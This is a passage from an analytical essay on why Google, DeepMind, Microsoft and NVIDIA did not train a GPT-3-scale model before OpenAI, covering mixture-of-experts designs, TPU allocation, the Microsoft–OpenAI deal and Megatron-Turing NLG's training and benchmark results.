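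DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, was separate from Google Brain. Branwen thought its leaders expected to reach general intelligence by imitating the brain one module at a time, which left little room for a single huge language model. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former employee instead stressed how the laboratory chose projects. It valued papers in elite journals and had built its reputation on problems with a clear test of success, such as Go and protein folding, whereas nobody could know in advance how far a language model's loss had to fall before the model became useful. Both explanations may be right. Cost is a poor explanation, because DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had taken half as much compute as GPT-3, according to an OpenAI estimate that Branwen cites. DeepMind changed course quickly, and by the end of 2020 it had trained Gopher, a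 dense language model with 280 billion parameters.

### A cheaper way to add parameters

In 2020, Google Brain trained models with more parameters than GPT-3, but they were mixtures of experts, a sparse design that Shazeer had adapted for language models in 2016.

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block. A mixture of experts has many such blocks in one layer, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them:

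1. A small network, the router, multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix that has one row per expert. It turns the results into probabilities g₁, g₂, …, gₙ.
2. The program selects the k experts with the highest probabilities.
3. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

The number of parameters depends mainly on n, the number of experts, while the computation depends on k, the number of experts each token goes to. If each expert has 10 million parameters, a layer with 1,000 experts has 10 billion. A token that goes to two of them uses only 20 million parameters, plus a few for the router.

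The experts still have to fit in memory, so developers spread them over many processors and send tokens between processors to reach them. The router can also come to overuse some experts, because an expert that gets more tokens learns faster, and the router then chooses it even more often. Developers therefore add to the loss a penalty that rises when tokens are unevenly distributed among the experts.

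In June 2020, Dmitry Lepikhin and colleagues at Google published GShard, which used this design to translate 100 languages into English. Their largest model had about 600 billion parameters, with up to 2,048 experts in a layer, and each token went to at most two of them. According to Patterson and colleagues, Google trained it in April 2020 with 1.33 × 10²² operations. It had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took only 4% as much compute to train, slightly less than Turing-NLG took.

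The sparse model was a good choice for translation. Lepikhin and colleagues also trained a dense model with 2.3 billion parameters, which took about ten times as much processor time as the sparse one and translated less well. The team therefore had good reason to work on adding experts rather than building a larger dense network.

William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer published the Switch Transformer in January 2021. They simplified the router so that each token went to one expert, and scaled the model to 1.6 trillion parameters. Some of their smaller sparse models learned up to seven times as fast as a T5 model on the same hardware. Google used 8.2 × 10²² operations to train the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, about a quarter of GPT-3's total and less than it had used for Meena.

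These models tested a different idea from GPT-3's. According to Patterson and colleagues, GShard used 0.25% of its parameters for each token, and the Switch Transformer used 0.1%. That is roughly 1.5 billion parameters in both cases, about as many as the largest GPT-2 has. Extra experts help a model store more information, but they don't increase the computation it can apply to a difficult token.

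Fedus and colleagues' 1.6-trillion-parameter model got 87.7% of answers exactly right on SQuAD, a reading test. Their 395-billion-parameter model, which used about ten times as much computation per token, got 89.6%.

The sparse models are strong evidence against the idea that Google had lost interest in large models. They also came too early to be a response to GPT-3, since Google trained GShard the month before OpenAI published its paper. But they can't have used up the processors a large dense model would have needed, because GShard took only about three days on as many chips as Meena had used for a month. If sparse models did crowd out a dense one, it was by attracting people who already wanted huge networks.

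In February 2026, Dean argued in another podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, that sparsity had been the right approach all along. The episode's summary mentions models with trillions of parameters that use only 1% to 5% of them at a time. That is at least four times GShard's share and ten times the Switch Transformer's. Google's early sparse models probably had the right design but used too little computation per token to compete with GPT-3 as general language models.

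### The market for chips

Luan, who led Google's language-model work for about a year after leaving OpenAI, blamed the way Google Brain allocated its processors. Under what he called the Brain Credit Marketplace, each researcher received credits to buy time on chips, at a price that depended on supply and demand. He told Latent Space that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work.

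Suppose 20 researchers have equal credits and 1,000 chips are available. If they all bid, each gets about 50 chips. A project that needs all 1,000 chips for a month needs everyone's credits, so the other 19 researchers must either join it or stop their own experiments. The market may be a fair way to support 20 small projects, but it gives researchers no simple way to decide that one large project is worth more than all of them together. Luan said Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs. In his opinion, OpenAI won because it concentrated on a few big bets.

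Luan's account serves his own interests, since it credits the strategy he helped set at OpenAI and he gave it while running Adept, a start-up that he said would succeed through the same kind of focus. His year at Google also came after OpenAI had scaled up GPT-3, so he didn't see how the market worked when Google was choosing its projects in 2019.

The record of large training runs fits his account only in part:

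| Google model | Trained | Parameters | TPU chips | Days | Compute (10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | September 2019 | 11 billion, dense | 512 | 20 | 4.05 |
| Meena | December 2019 | 2.6 billion, dense | 1,024 | 30 | 11.2 |
| GShard | April 2020 | 600 billion, sparse | 1,024 | 3.1 | 1.33 |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1.6 trillion, sparse | 1,024 | 27 | 8.22 |

Google trained Meena on 1,024 chips, which made up a full pod, the unit in which it built these machines. Its rules in December 2019, whatever they were, let one team use a full pod for a month. The same chip time could have trained a model of roughly 100 billion parameters on fewer tokens, so the market can't be why Google trained one with only 2.6 billion.

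A run as large as GPT-3 would have been harder to arrange. At the speed of the Meena run, it would have occupied a pod for 84 days, and its developers would also have needed time for smaller trials. By Luan's description, they would have had to keep their colleagues' support for about three months before they had a finished model to show. The market therefore better explains why Google did not train a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens than why it did not train any large dense model.

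Dean said he would "somewhat agree" when an interviewer from Latent Space put Luan's argument to him. He recalled writing in a one-page memo that it was stupid to fragment Google's resources. Google Brain and other Google research teams had their own language and image models, while DeepMind was working on Chinchilla and Flamingo. This divided the best people as well as the chips. Dean proposed a single effort to build one model, which became Gemini.

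Chinchilla and Flamingo date from 2022, so the memo is evidence that fragmentation was still a serious problem two years after GPT-3, but not that it had prevented a rival to GPT-3 in 2019. Dean's criticism is more believable because he had helped to run the organization, although he also presented his own memo as the cure. He was Google's chief scientist when he gave the interview. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Dean was leaving to start a company, in which Google will invest.

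### What counted as a good result

Google Brain gave its researchers a great deal of freedom, which had produced the transformer. *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) describes a culture in which ideas came from the bottom up. For some time, promotion depended partly on whether people outside the company considered a researcher's work significant. A researcher who worked on machine learning for smell, not on language models, began the essay while at Google and finished it after being laid off in January 2023.

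Such incentives favour a new method with a few authors over a very large version of an old one. OpenAI's researchers knew they were breaking with this convention. Luan recalled helping with the GPT-2 paper and realizing that its description of the model was extremely short, because the model was a standard transformer. He and Alec Radford expected established researchers to complain that the paper contained nothing new. Luan told Latent Space that this no longer mattered at OpenAI.

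Google sometimes backed large projects that did not centre on a new method. T5 was a study of existing methods and Meena was a test of a larger network, and Google gave both projects hundreds of chips, published their results and promoted them. Its researchers could evidently build a project around scale when they had a measure that scale seemed likely to improve.

The benchmarks Google's teams used gave them little reason to train much larger models. Fine-tuned T5 was already so close to the human score on SuperGLUE that a model ten times its size could hardly have scored much higher, and its developers wanted cheaper methods. GPT-3 stood out in few-shot learning, which Google's teams were not using to compare their models. It trailed T5 on SuperGLUE, so a researcher who looked only at that benchmark could have concluded that Google had chosen the better method.

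Google also had to consider its products. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview, Dean described a translation system from 2007 that used counts of five-word sequences in 2 trillion words of text. It had won a government contest by a wide margin, but took 12 hours to translate a sentence. Dean spent two or three months redesigning it to translate a sentence in about a tenth of a second, which made it fast enough for Google to use.

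GPT-3 was awkwardly large by this standard. Its 175 billion parameters alone take up 350 GB at 2 bytes each, enough to fill the memory of 11 of the TPUs used to train Meena. BERT-large takes up less than 1 GB, and Google had begun using BERT in its search engine in October 2019. A search company had good reasons to prefer small models. OpenAI had no comparable service to run, so it could train a model first and look for uses later.

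If Google chose which models to build based on product needs, that would fit Branwen's view that Google Brain was too practical to spend a lot on speculative research. He expected it to build something like GShard because Google could use the result in Google Translate. But practical aims can't explain Meena, which took more compute than GShard and T5 combined and never became a public product under that name.

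### Chatbots that stayed inside Google

Google announced Meena in January 2020 but did not release a demonstration for outsiders to try. Adiwardana and Luong wrote in their blog post that this was because safety and bias were still difficult problems. They said the company was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the model's parameters and might release them in the coming months, but it did not.

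Brin later said Google was "too scared" to bring its models to people because chatbots say dumb things, though he didn't mention Meena by name. Hundreds of millions of people rely on Google for information, so it had more to lose from false or offensive answers than OpenAI did.

Some people at Google thought the technology was too important to treat this way. Patel and Nishball (2023) reported in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that Meena had prompted Shazeer to write an internal memo titled "MEENA Eats The World." He predicted that language models would become part of many areas of people's lives and account for most of the world's computation. They wrote that decision-makers mostly ignored the memo and that some laughed at it.

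The memo is better evidence that Google's managers underestimated the demand for chatbots than that they turned down a specific model, though people sometimes treat it as a rejected plan for a Google GPT-3. Patel and Nishball don't reproduce the text, and they describe a prediction about how widely people would use language models, not a request for a larger training run. Their article is also unreliable on scale. It says GPT-3 used more than 4,000 times as much compute as Meena, but the developers' own measurements give a ratio of 2.8.

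Fear of embarrassment can stop a company from releasing a model without stopping it from training one. Google trained Meena and kept it private, and later did the same with LaMDA for more than a year. OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 in February 2019 because people might misuse it, released it that November, and still went on to train GPT-3. T5 and GShard weren't chatbots, so worries about what a chatbot might say can hardly have limited their size.

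Caution could still have had an indirect effect, by giving Google another reason to doubt the value of a large run. If a company doesn't intend to release a chatbot, a better one brings in no money and few users, so its developers have a weaker case for three months on a pod. Without users, Google also had little chance to discover what people would do with a model that could follow instructions from a few examples.

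### What changed after GPT-3

Google's next large chatbot, LaMDA, helps to decide between these explanations. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that the 137-billion-parameter model took 57.7 days to train on 1,024 chips, the same number and type that Google had used for Meena. The run took 3.55 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than GPT-3's. Google therefore did not need a larger machine to match GPT-3's training compute, but it did have to reserve a pod for about two months, instead of one as for Meena, and use it more efficiently.

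In April 2022 Google published PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. Branwen wrote that year that Google Brain and DeepMind had both moved a long way towards scaling since May 2020, though he still thought mixtures of experts had been a distraction. This shift is the best evidence that doubt was the main obstacle, because GPT-3 had changed what researchers expected from a large dense model far more than what Google's chips could do.

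The market for chips strengthens this explanation. When a large run needs the agreement of many colleagues, mild doubts among most of them can stop a project that a few people strongly believe in. At OpenAI, a group that was more confident about scaling than most of its colleagues got its run. After GPT-3, the same colleagues at Google would have been easier to persuade, even under the same rules for sharing chips.

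The sparse models are also consistent with this explanation if researchers doubted the value of spending more computation on each token, rather than the value of larger models in general. Fine-tuned benchmarks and the cost of running a product gave them specific reasons for that doubt. The explanations conflict only in their strongest forms. Google can't have been indifferent to size, since it was training a model with 600 billion parameters, and its rules can't have made big projects impossible, since Meena had a pod to itself for a month.

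Most of this evidence consists of recollections by people who already knew that GPT-3 had worked. Google's planning documents from late 2019 would be more informative. Lawsuits have made some of the industry's internal messages public, but the messages from Musk v. Altman described in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* concern OpenAI. In 2015, for example, Elon Musk suggested calling the new laboratory Freemind, as a contrast to DeepMind. The messages are evidence that OpenAI's founders took their rival seriously, but they don't explain how Google decided what to train.

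## Why did Microsoft and NVIDIA not train such a model themselves?

Microsoft provided the computer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and NVIDIA made the computer's GPUs, but neither company designed the model. In 2019 Microsoft's leaders believed the company was years behind Google at training large networks, and they backed OpenAI instead of waiting for their own researchers to catch up. NVIDIA trained language models mainly to show what its hardware could do and to learn how to improve it, and had little to gain from owning the largest one.

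### Six months to train BERT

*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is an email exchange of 12 June 2019 about a possible investment in OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, admitting that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed at playing games. He became worried when they used the infrastructure from that work to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

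Scott's example was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft took about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so by Scott's count it had gained a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on one of the question-answering measures that Microsoft tracked. Scott wrote that Microsoft's core deep-learning teams were very small and, even with more resources, would need time to learn to work at a larger scale. He judged that the company was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

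Microsoft's difficulty more likely came from software, networks and lack of experience, because the computation itself can't explain the six months. In August 2019 NVIDIA trained BERT-large in 47 minutes on 1,472 V100 GPUs, and in under three days on a single server with 16 of them. Microsoft could buy the same servers, and NVIDIA named Microsoft that month as an early user of its software for language models.

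Scott was arguing for a deal with OpenAI, so he had a reason to make the gap sound large. Only eight months later, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which is 50 times the size of BERT-large, though it relied on NVIDIA's servers and code. But Scott was also privately admitting a failure to his boss a year before GPT-3 came out, which makes the email better evidence than most later recollections. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, as Confino (2024) explained in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. The public version has long redactions, which may hide arguments on the other side.

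### From turning OpenAI away to investing in it

Microsoft had previously refused to spend heavily on OpenAI, according to documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies, which the technology news site GeekWire examined. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 GPU servers to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost ruled out the deal, and OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as just a supplier of GPUs. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough.

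By June 2019 Scott and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, were asking the board to approve a $1 billion investment. GeekWire described their memo when Scott testified in May 2026. Scott warned that "gaps in experience and talent" would make a programme of Microsoft's own "time-consuming and risky". He also argued that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, needed a customer at the frontier of AI, so that Microsoft could learn from its demands what infrastructure to build. Google's own researchers already filled that role for Google.

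The companies announced the investment on 22 July 2019. Microsoft (2019) said the goal was to build a platform on which OpenAI would create new AI technologies, and OpenAI (2019) said Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. According to GeekWire's documents, Microsoft also got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest a second billion.

Nadella recalled in a deposition that Gates had preferred that Microsoft "just do our own". Nadella said he and Scott had decided otherwise because OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than other approaches. He said this long after GPT-3 had succeeded, but Scott's email of June 2019 partly supports him, since its examples of what Microsoft was missing were BERT, web search and autocomplete in Gmail. Hood gave a more commercial reason in July 2019, writing that if OpenAI did well,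 Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped share of OpenAI's profits.

### Ten thousand GPUs for OpenAI

In May 2020 Microsoft unveiled a supercomputer it had built with OpenAI. ITPro's *Microsoft, in collaboration with OpenAI, unveils AI supercomputer* (2020) reported that it had 10,000 GPUs and that Microsoft had developed it exclusively to train OpenAI's models. According to GeekWire, the companies had built their first supercomputer within six months of the 2019 deal, which would be by January 2020, before Microsoft announced Turing-NLG. Scott's September 2020 blog post for Microsoft confirmed that GPT-3 was trained on Azure's supercomputer.

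Turing-NLG had a far smaller share of Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft gave a figure of 256 GPUs, and NVIDIA's slides gave 400. At the speed that GPT-3 reached on OpenAI's machine, the whole Turing-NLG run would have taken about 18 hours. By contrast, if the Turing team had tried to train GPT-3 on 400 GPUs at Turing-NLG's speed of 41.4 trillion operations a second each, the time would have been

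3.14 × 10²³ / (400 × 4.14 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds

or about seven months. OpenAI's run took 15 days.

By May 2020, the ZeRO team had run models of up to 170 billion parameters in short speed tests, so memory was no longer the obstacle. Microsoft had the software for a model nearly the size of GPT-3 and a computer fast enough to train one, but it had committed that computer to OpenAI.

Nadella testified about this choice in May 2026. GeekWire reported that he called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. This is the most direct evidence that Microsoft's researchers and OpenAI competed for computers, though GeekWire's account doesn't mention the Turing team or how many GPUs were diverted. Nadella also had an interest in stressing the sacrifice,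 because Microsoft was a defendant. He told the jury that its investments had "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

Other documents might show whether the Turing team asked for a larger run. GeekWire noted that the exhibits released before the trial were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so his lawyers had little reason to look for arguments between Microsoft's teams over GPUs.

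### What Turing-NLG was for

Even with more GPUs, the Turing team might not have chosen to train a model like GPT-3. Microsoft described Project Turing as an applied research group that brought deep learning into products such as Bing, Office and Xbox. One of its problems was that people rarely summarize their emails, spreadsheets or presentations, so the group had few examples for training a model to summarize them. A pre-trained model that needed fewer labelled examples would save Microsoft money.

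For these uses, 17 billion parameters was already a lot. At 2 bytes each, they take up 34 GB, slightly more than the memory of one V100. A model ten times as large would have needed about ten times as much computation for every summary or answer, and nobody had yet shown that such a model would work without fine-tuning.

Microsoft also used Turing-NLG to demonstrate DeepSpeed, free training software it released the same day. When it announced OpenAI's supercomputer, Microsoft introduced a new version of DeepSpeed and said it would soon release its Turing models, with recipes for training them on Azure. It offered the same kinds of processors and networks to customers who didn't need a dedicated supercomputer. Anyone who used the free software to train a large model was a potential customer for those machines. A model about one and a half times the size of T5, the previous largest, was enough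 to advertise the software, and Microsoft could train it on a few hundred GPUs.

### Did Microsoft pass on the bet or make it through OpenAI?

The argument that Microsoft passed up the chance to train such a model itself rests on who made the research decisions. Scott and Nadella had the money to build a large programme, and Gates wanted them to. Instead, OpenAI's researchers studied how loss changes with scale, chose 175 billion parameters and trained the model. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of the development of its core intellectual property and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI.

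But Microsoft also took a large financial risk on OpenAI, which few companies would have done if they merely doubted large models. *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*, Eassa's report on a 2021 talk by NVIDIA's Bryan Catanzaro, estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $12 million. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI would have paid for more than 80 such runs. Microsoft also reserved a 10,000-GPU machine for OpenAI when its own teams were short of computing power.

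In September 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper, Microsoft also announced an exclusive licence to the model. OpenAI (2020) said that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products and services, while OpenAI would continue to sell access through its own online service. The 2019 deal already included a commercial licence, so Microsoft could expect to benefit from whatever OpenAI built. If Microsoft's Turing team had trained a model like GPT-3, it would have duplicated work that Microsoft was already paying for.

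The second reading is therefore closer to the truth, but in July 2019 Microsoft bet on OpenAI and on large-scale computing in general, not on a 175-billion-parameter language model. The readable parts of Scott's email are about infrastructure, talent and Google's products, with no mention of models that learn a task from a few examples. Microsoft deserves credit for funding the computer, but there is no sign that its leaders foresaw what OpenAI would do with it.

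### What would a chip maker gain from the largest model?

NVIDIA had no deal with OpenAI to explain its choice, but its business was different from Microsoft's. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads NVIDIA's applied deep-learning research and named Megatron, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, that the project was meant to show that people could make the best large transformers with NVIDIA's systems. He recalled that after the transformer appeared in 2017, some other companies had claimed that only hardware other than NVIDIA's could train such models. He didn't name the companies and thought they had later withdrawn the claims, so this part of his story is hard to check.

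NVIDIA's publications fit his account. The company announced its 8.3-billion-parameter model alongside speed records for training and running BERT, and Catanzaro said the work would help organizations create new services for their customers. Shoeybi and colleagues listed the release of their code, including the tools for training and testing, among the paper's main contributions. NVIDIA did care about size, since it described Project Megatron as an effort to create the largest transformers, but the model's record size also helped advertise its computers.

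When Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a model twice as large as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, in February 2020, NVIDIA publicized it. NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World’s Largest Transformer Language Model* pointed out that Microsoft had used 16 NVIDIA servers and the Megatron software. NVIDIA saw Microsoft as a satisfied customer, whereas a company that hoped to profit from owning the best model would have treated Turing-NLG as a setback.

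Training models also helps NVIDIA design its chips. Catanzaro said that the company can't just ask its customers what they need, because the findings that matter most for design are expensive to obtain and customers keep them secret. Kari Briski, an NVIDIA vice president, said in Stack Overflow's *Even the chip makers are making LLMs* (2026) that her teams look for difficult workloads and tell the chip designers every day what problems they run into. This work influenced, for example, how NVIDIA's chips handle low-precision numbers, which take up less memory. Catanzaro and Briski were both explaining Nemotron, NVIDIA's current family of open models, so their statements are weaker evidence about the company's plans in 2019. But Briski also said that NVIDIA had worked on large language models since 2018.

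NVIDIA did not need to finish training a model as large as GPT-3 for either purpose. Engineers can measure a model's speed, memory use and network traffic in a few training steps. Training for the remaining weeks produces a model that writes well, which is useful mainly to a company with a product to put it in. NVIDIA had no search engine or office software, and selling access to a chatbot would have meant competing with some of its GPU customers. Catanzaro told Interconnects that NVIDIA's business depends on systems, not models.

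In his 2021 talk, by Eassa's account, he had said that economics was beginning to limit language modelling and that a single model might soon take more than $1 billion to train. Such a model would have to "reinvent an entire company" to be worth the money. NVIDIA could profit from these models without taking that risk, by selling computers to the companies that trained them.

NVIDIA would also have found GPT-3 difficult to train in 2019. At the speed of the Megatron run, its cluster of 1,472 V100s would have taken three to four months. At 16 bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters need 2.8 TB of memory, or at least 88 of those GPUs for one copy. Megatron's way of splitting layers worked well only within a server, which had 16 GPUs, so NVIDIA would first have had to write software that could divide a model efficiently among servers.

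### Megatron-Turing NLG, three times the size of GPT-3

In October 2021 the two companies announced that they had jointly trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters. NVIDIA introduced it in a blog post, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, and Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) gave the details in a paper with the same title. The model has 105 layers and a width of 20,480. According to the paper, its parameters, gradients and optimizer values alone take up more than 10 TB.

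The companies solved the problem of dividing a model among servers by combining three methods:

1. The 8 GPUs in a server split each layer, as in Megatron-LM.
2. A chain of 35 servers divides up the layers, with three in each server. Each server passes its results to the next, an arrangement known as pipeline parallelism.
3. Several such chains, of 280 GPUs each, train copies of the model on different text and combine their gradients.

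The weakness of a pipeline is that servers at the end of the chain have to wait for the first results. Developers therefore cut each batch into small pieces, so that the first server can start on the second piece while the next server works on the first. With m pieces and p stages, the share of time that the servers spend working is

m / (m + p − 1)

With 35 stages and a single piece, the servers work only 3% of the time. In the largest set-up that Smith and colleagues timed, 3,360 A100 GPUs held 12 copies of the model, and each copy handled 160 of the batch's 1,920 sequences. If each sequence is a separate piece, the servers work 82% of the time.

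A training step took 44.4 seconds in this set-up, so the full run of 270 billion tokens would take about five weeks. Training took 8.6 × 10²³ operations, by the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, or 2.7 times as many as GPT-3. The companies used Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer with 4,480 A100s, each with about two and a half times the peak speed of a V100. The run therefore shows that they could train a model larger than GPT-3 in 2021, but not that they could have done so in 2019.

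The new model beat GPT-3 on all seven tasks for which Smith and colleagues listed scores for both, though usually by little:

| Task | GPT-3, zero-shot | Megatron-Turing, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Megatron-Turing, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 76.6% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 45.5% | 47.9% | 46.8% | 47.9% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 60.5% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 84.8% |
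| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2% | 73.0% | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.9% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.0% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| ANLI, round 2 (whether a sentence follows) | 35.4% | 36.6% | 34.0% | 39.6% |

With examples in the input, four of the seven gains were under 1.2 points. Zero-shot accuracy on LAMBADA rose by about 2.4 points per doubling in size from Turing-NLG to GPT-3, but by only 0.2 points per doubling from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing. The largest gain in the table, 17.7 points on BoolQ, shrinks to 5.8 when both models get a single example, so much of it probably came from how well each model handled the question format.

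Some improvements were clearer. GPT-3 had done no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but Megatron-Turing got 58.5% right when given examples, compared with 50% for guessing. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues, examples raised its accuracy from 52% to 73%, while GPT-2 stayed near 50%. Specialized systems were still far ahead on most of the tasks. On the RACE questions, for instance, they reached 91.4%.

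A shortage of training text is the most likely reason that the extra size improved the model so little. Megatron-Turing trained on about 0.5 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. In 2020, OpenAI published a formula for the loss of models short of both parameters and text. It has a size term and a data term, and the larger one is the main limit. For GPT-3, the size term is about 79 and the data term about 60. For Megatron-Turing, they are 35 and 67, so text had become the main limit. The formula predicts a loss of 1.61 for Megatron-Turing, only 3% lower than the 1.66 it predicts for GPT-3. With three times as many tokens as GPT-3, Megatron-Turing's predicted loss would have been 9% lower than GPT-3's. These figures are rough, because the formula describes models trained until they stop improving. Megatron-Turing's measured loss of 1.85 can't be used to check the prediction, because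 Smith and colleagues calculated it on different text from OpenAI's.

Training on that much text would have taken about four months at the same speed, and the companies had collected only 339 billion tokens, so they would have had to repeat text. They could have used less compute by making the model smaller instead. By the Chinchilla paper's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for the compute they actually used would have had about 85 billion parameters, half as many as GPT-3, and been trained on 1.7 trillion tokens.

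In October 2021, before DeepMind published that result, NVIDIA presented the small amount of text as a strength. It wrote in a post that Megatron-Turing had trained on fewer tokens than earlier models, and took this as a sign that larger models learn faster. This view was consistent with OpenAI's advice to use most additional compute to make models larger. Building a larger model also suited Microsoft and NVIDIA because they wanted to demonstrate software for very large models, and a model with 85 billion parameters would not have set a size record.
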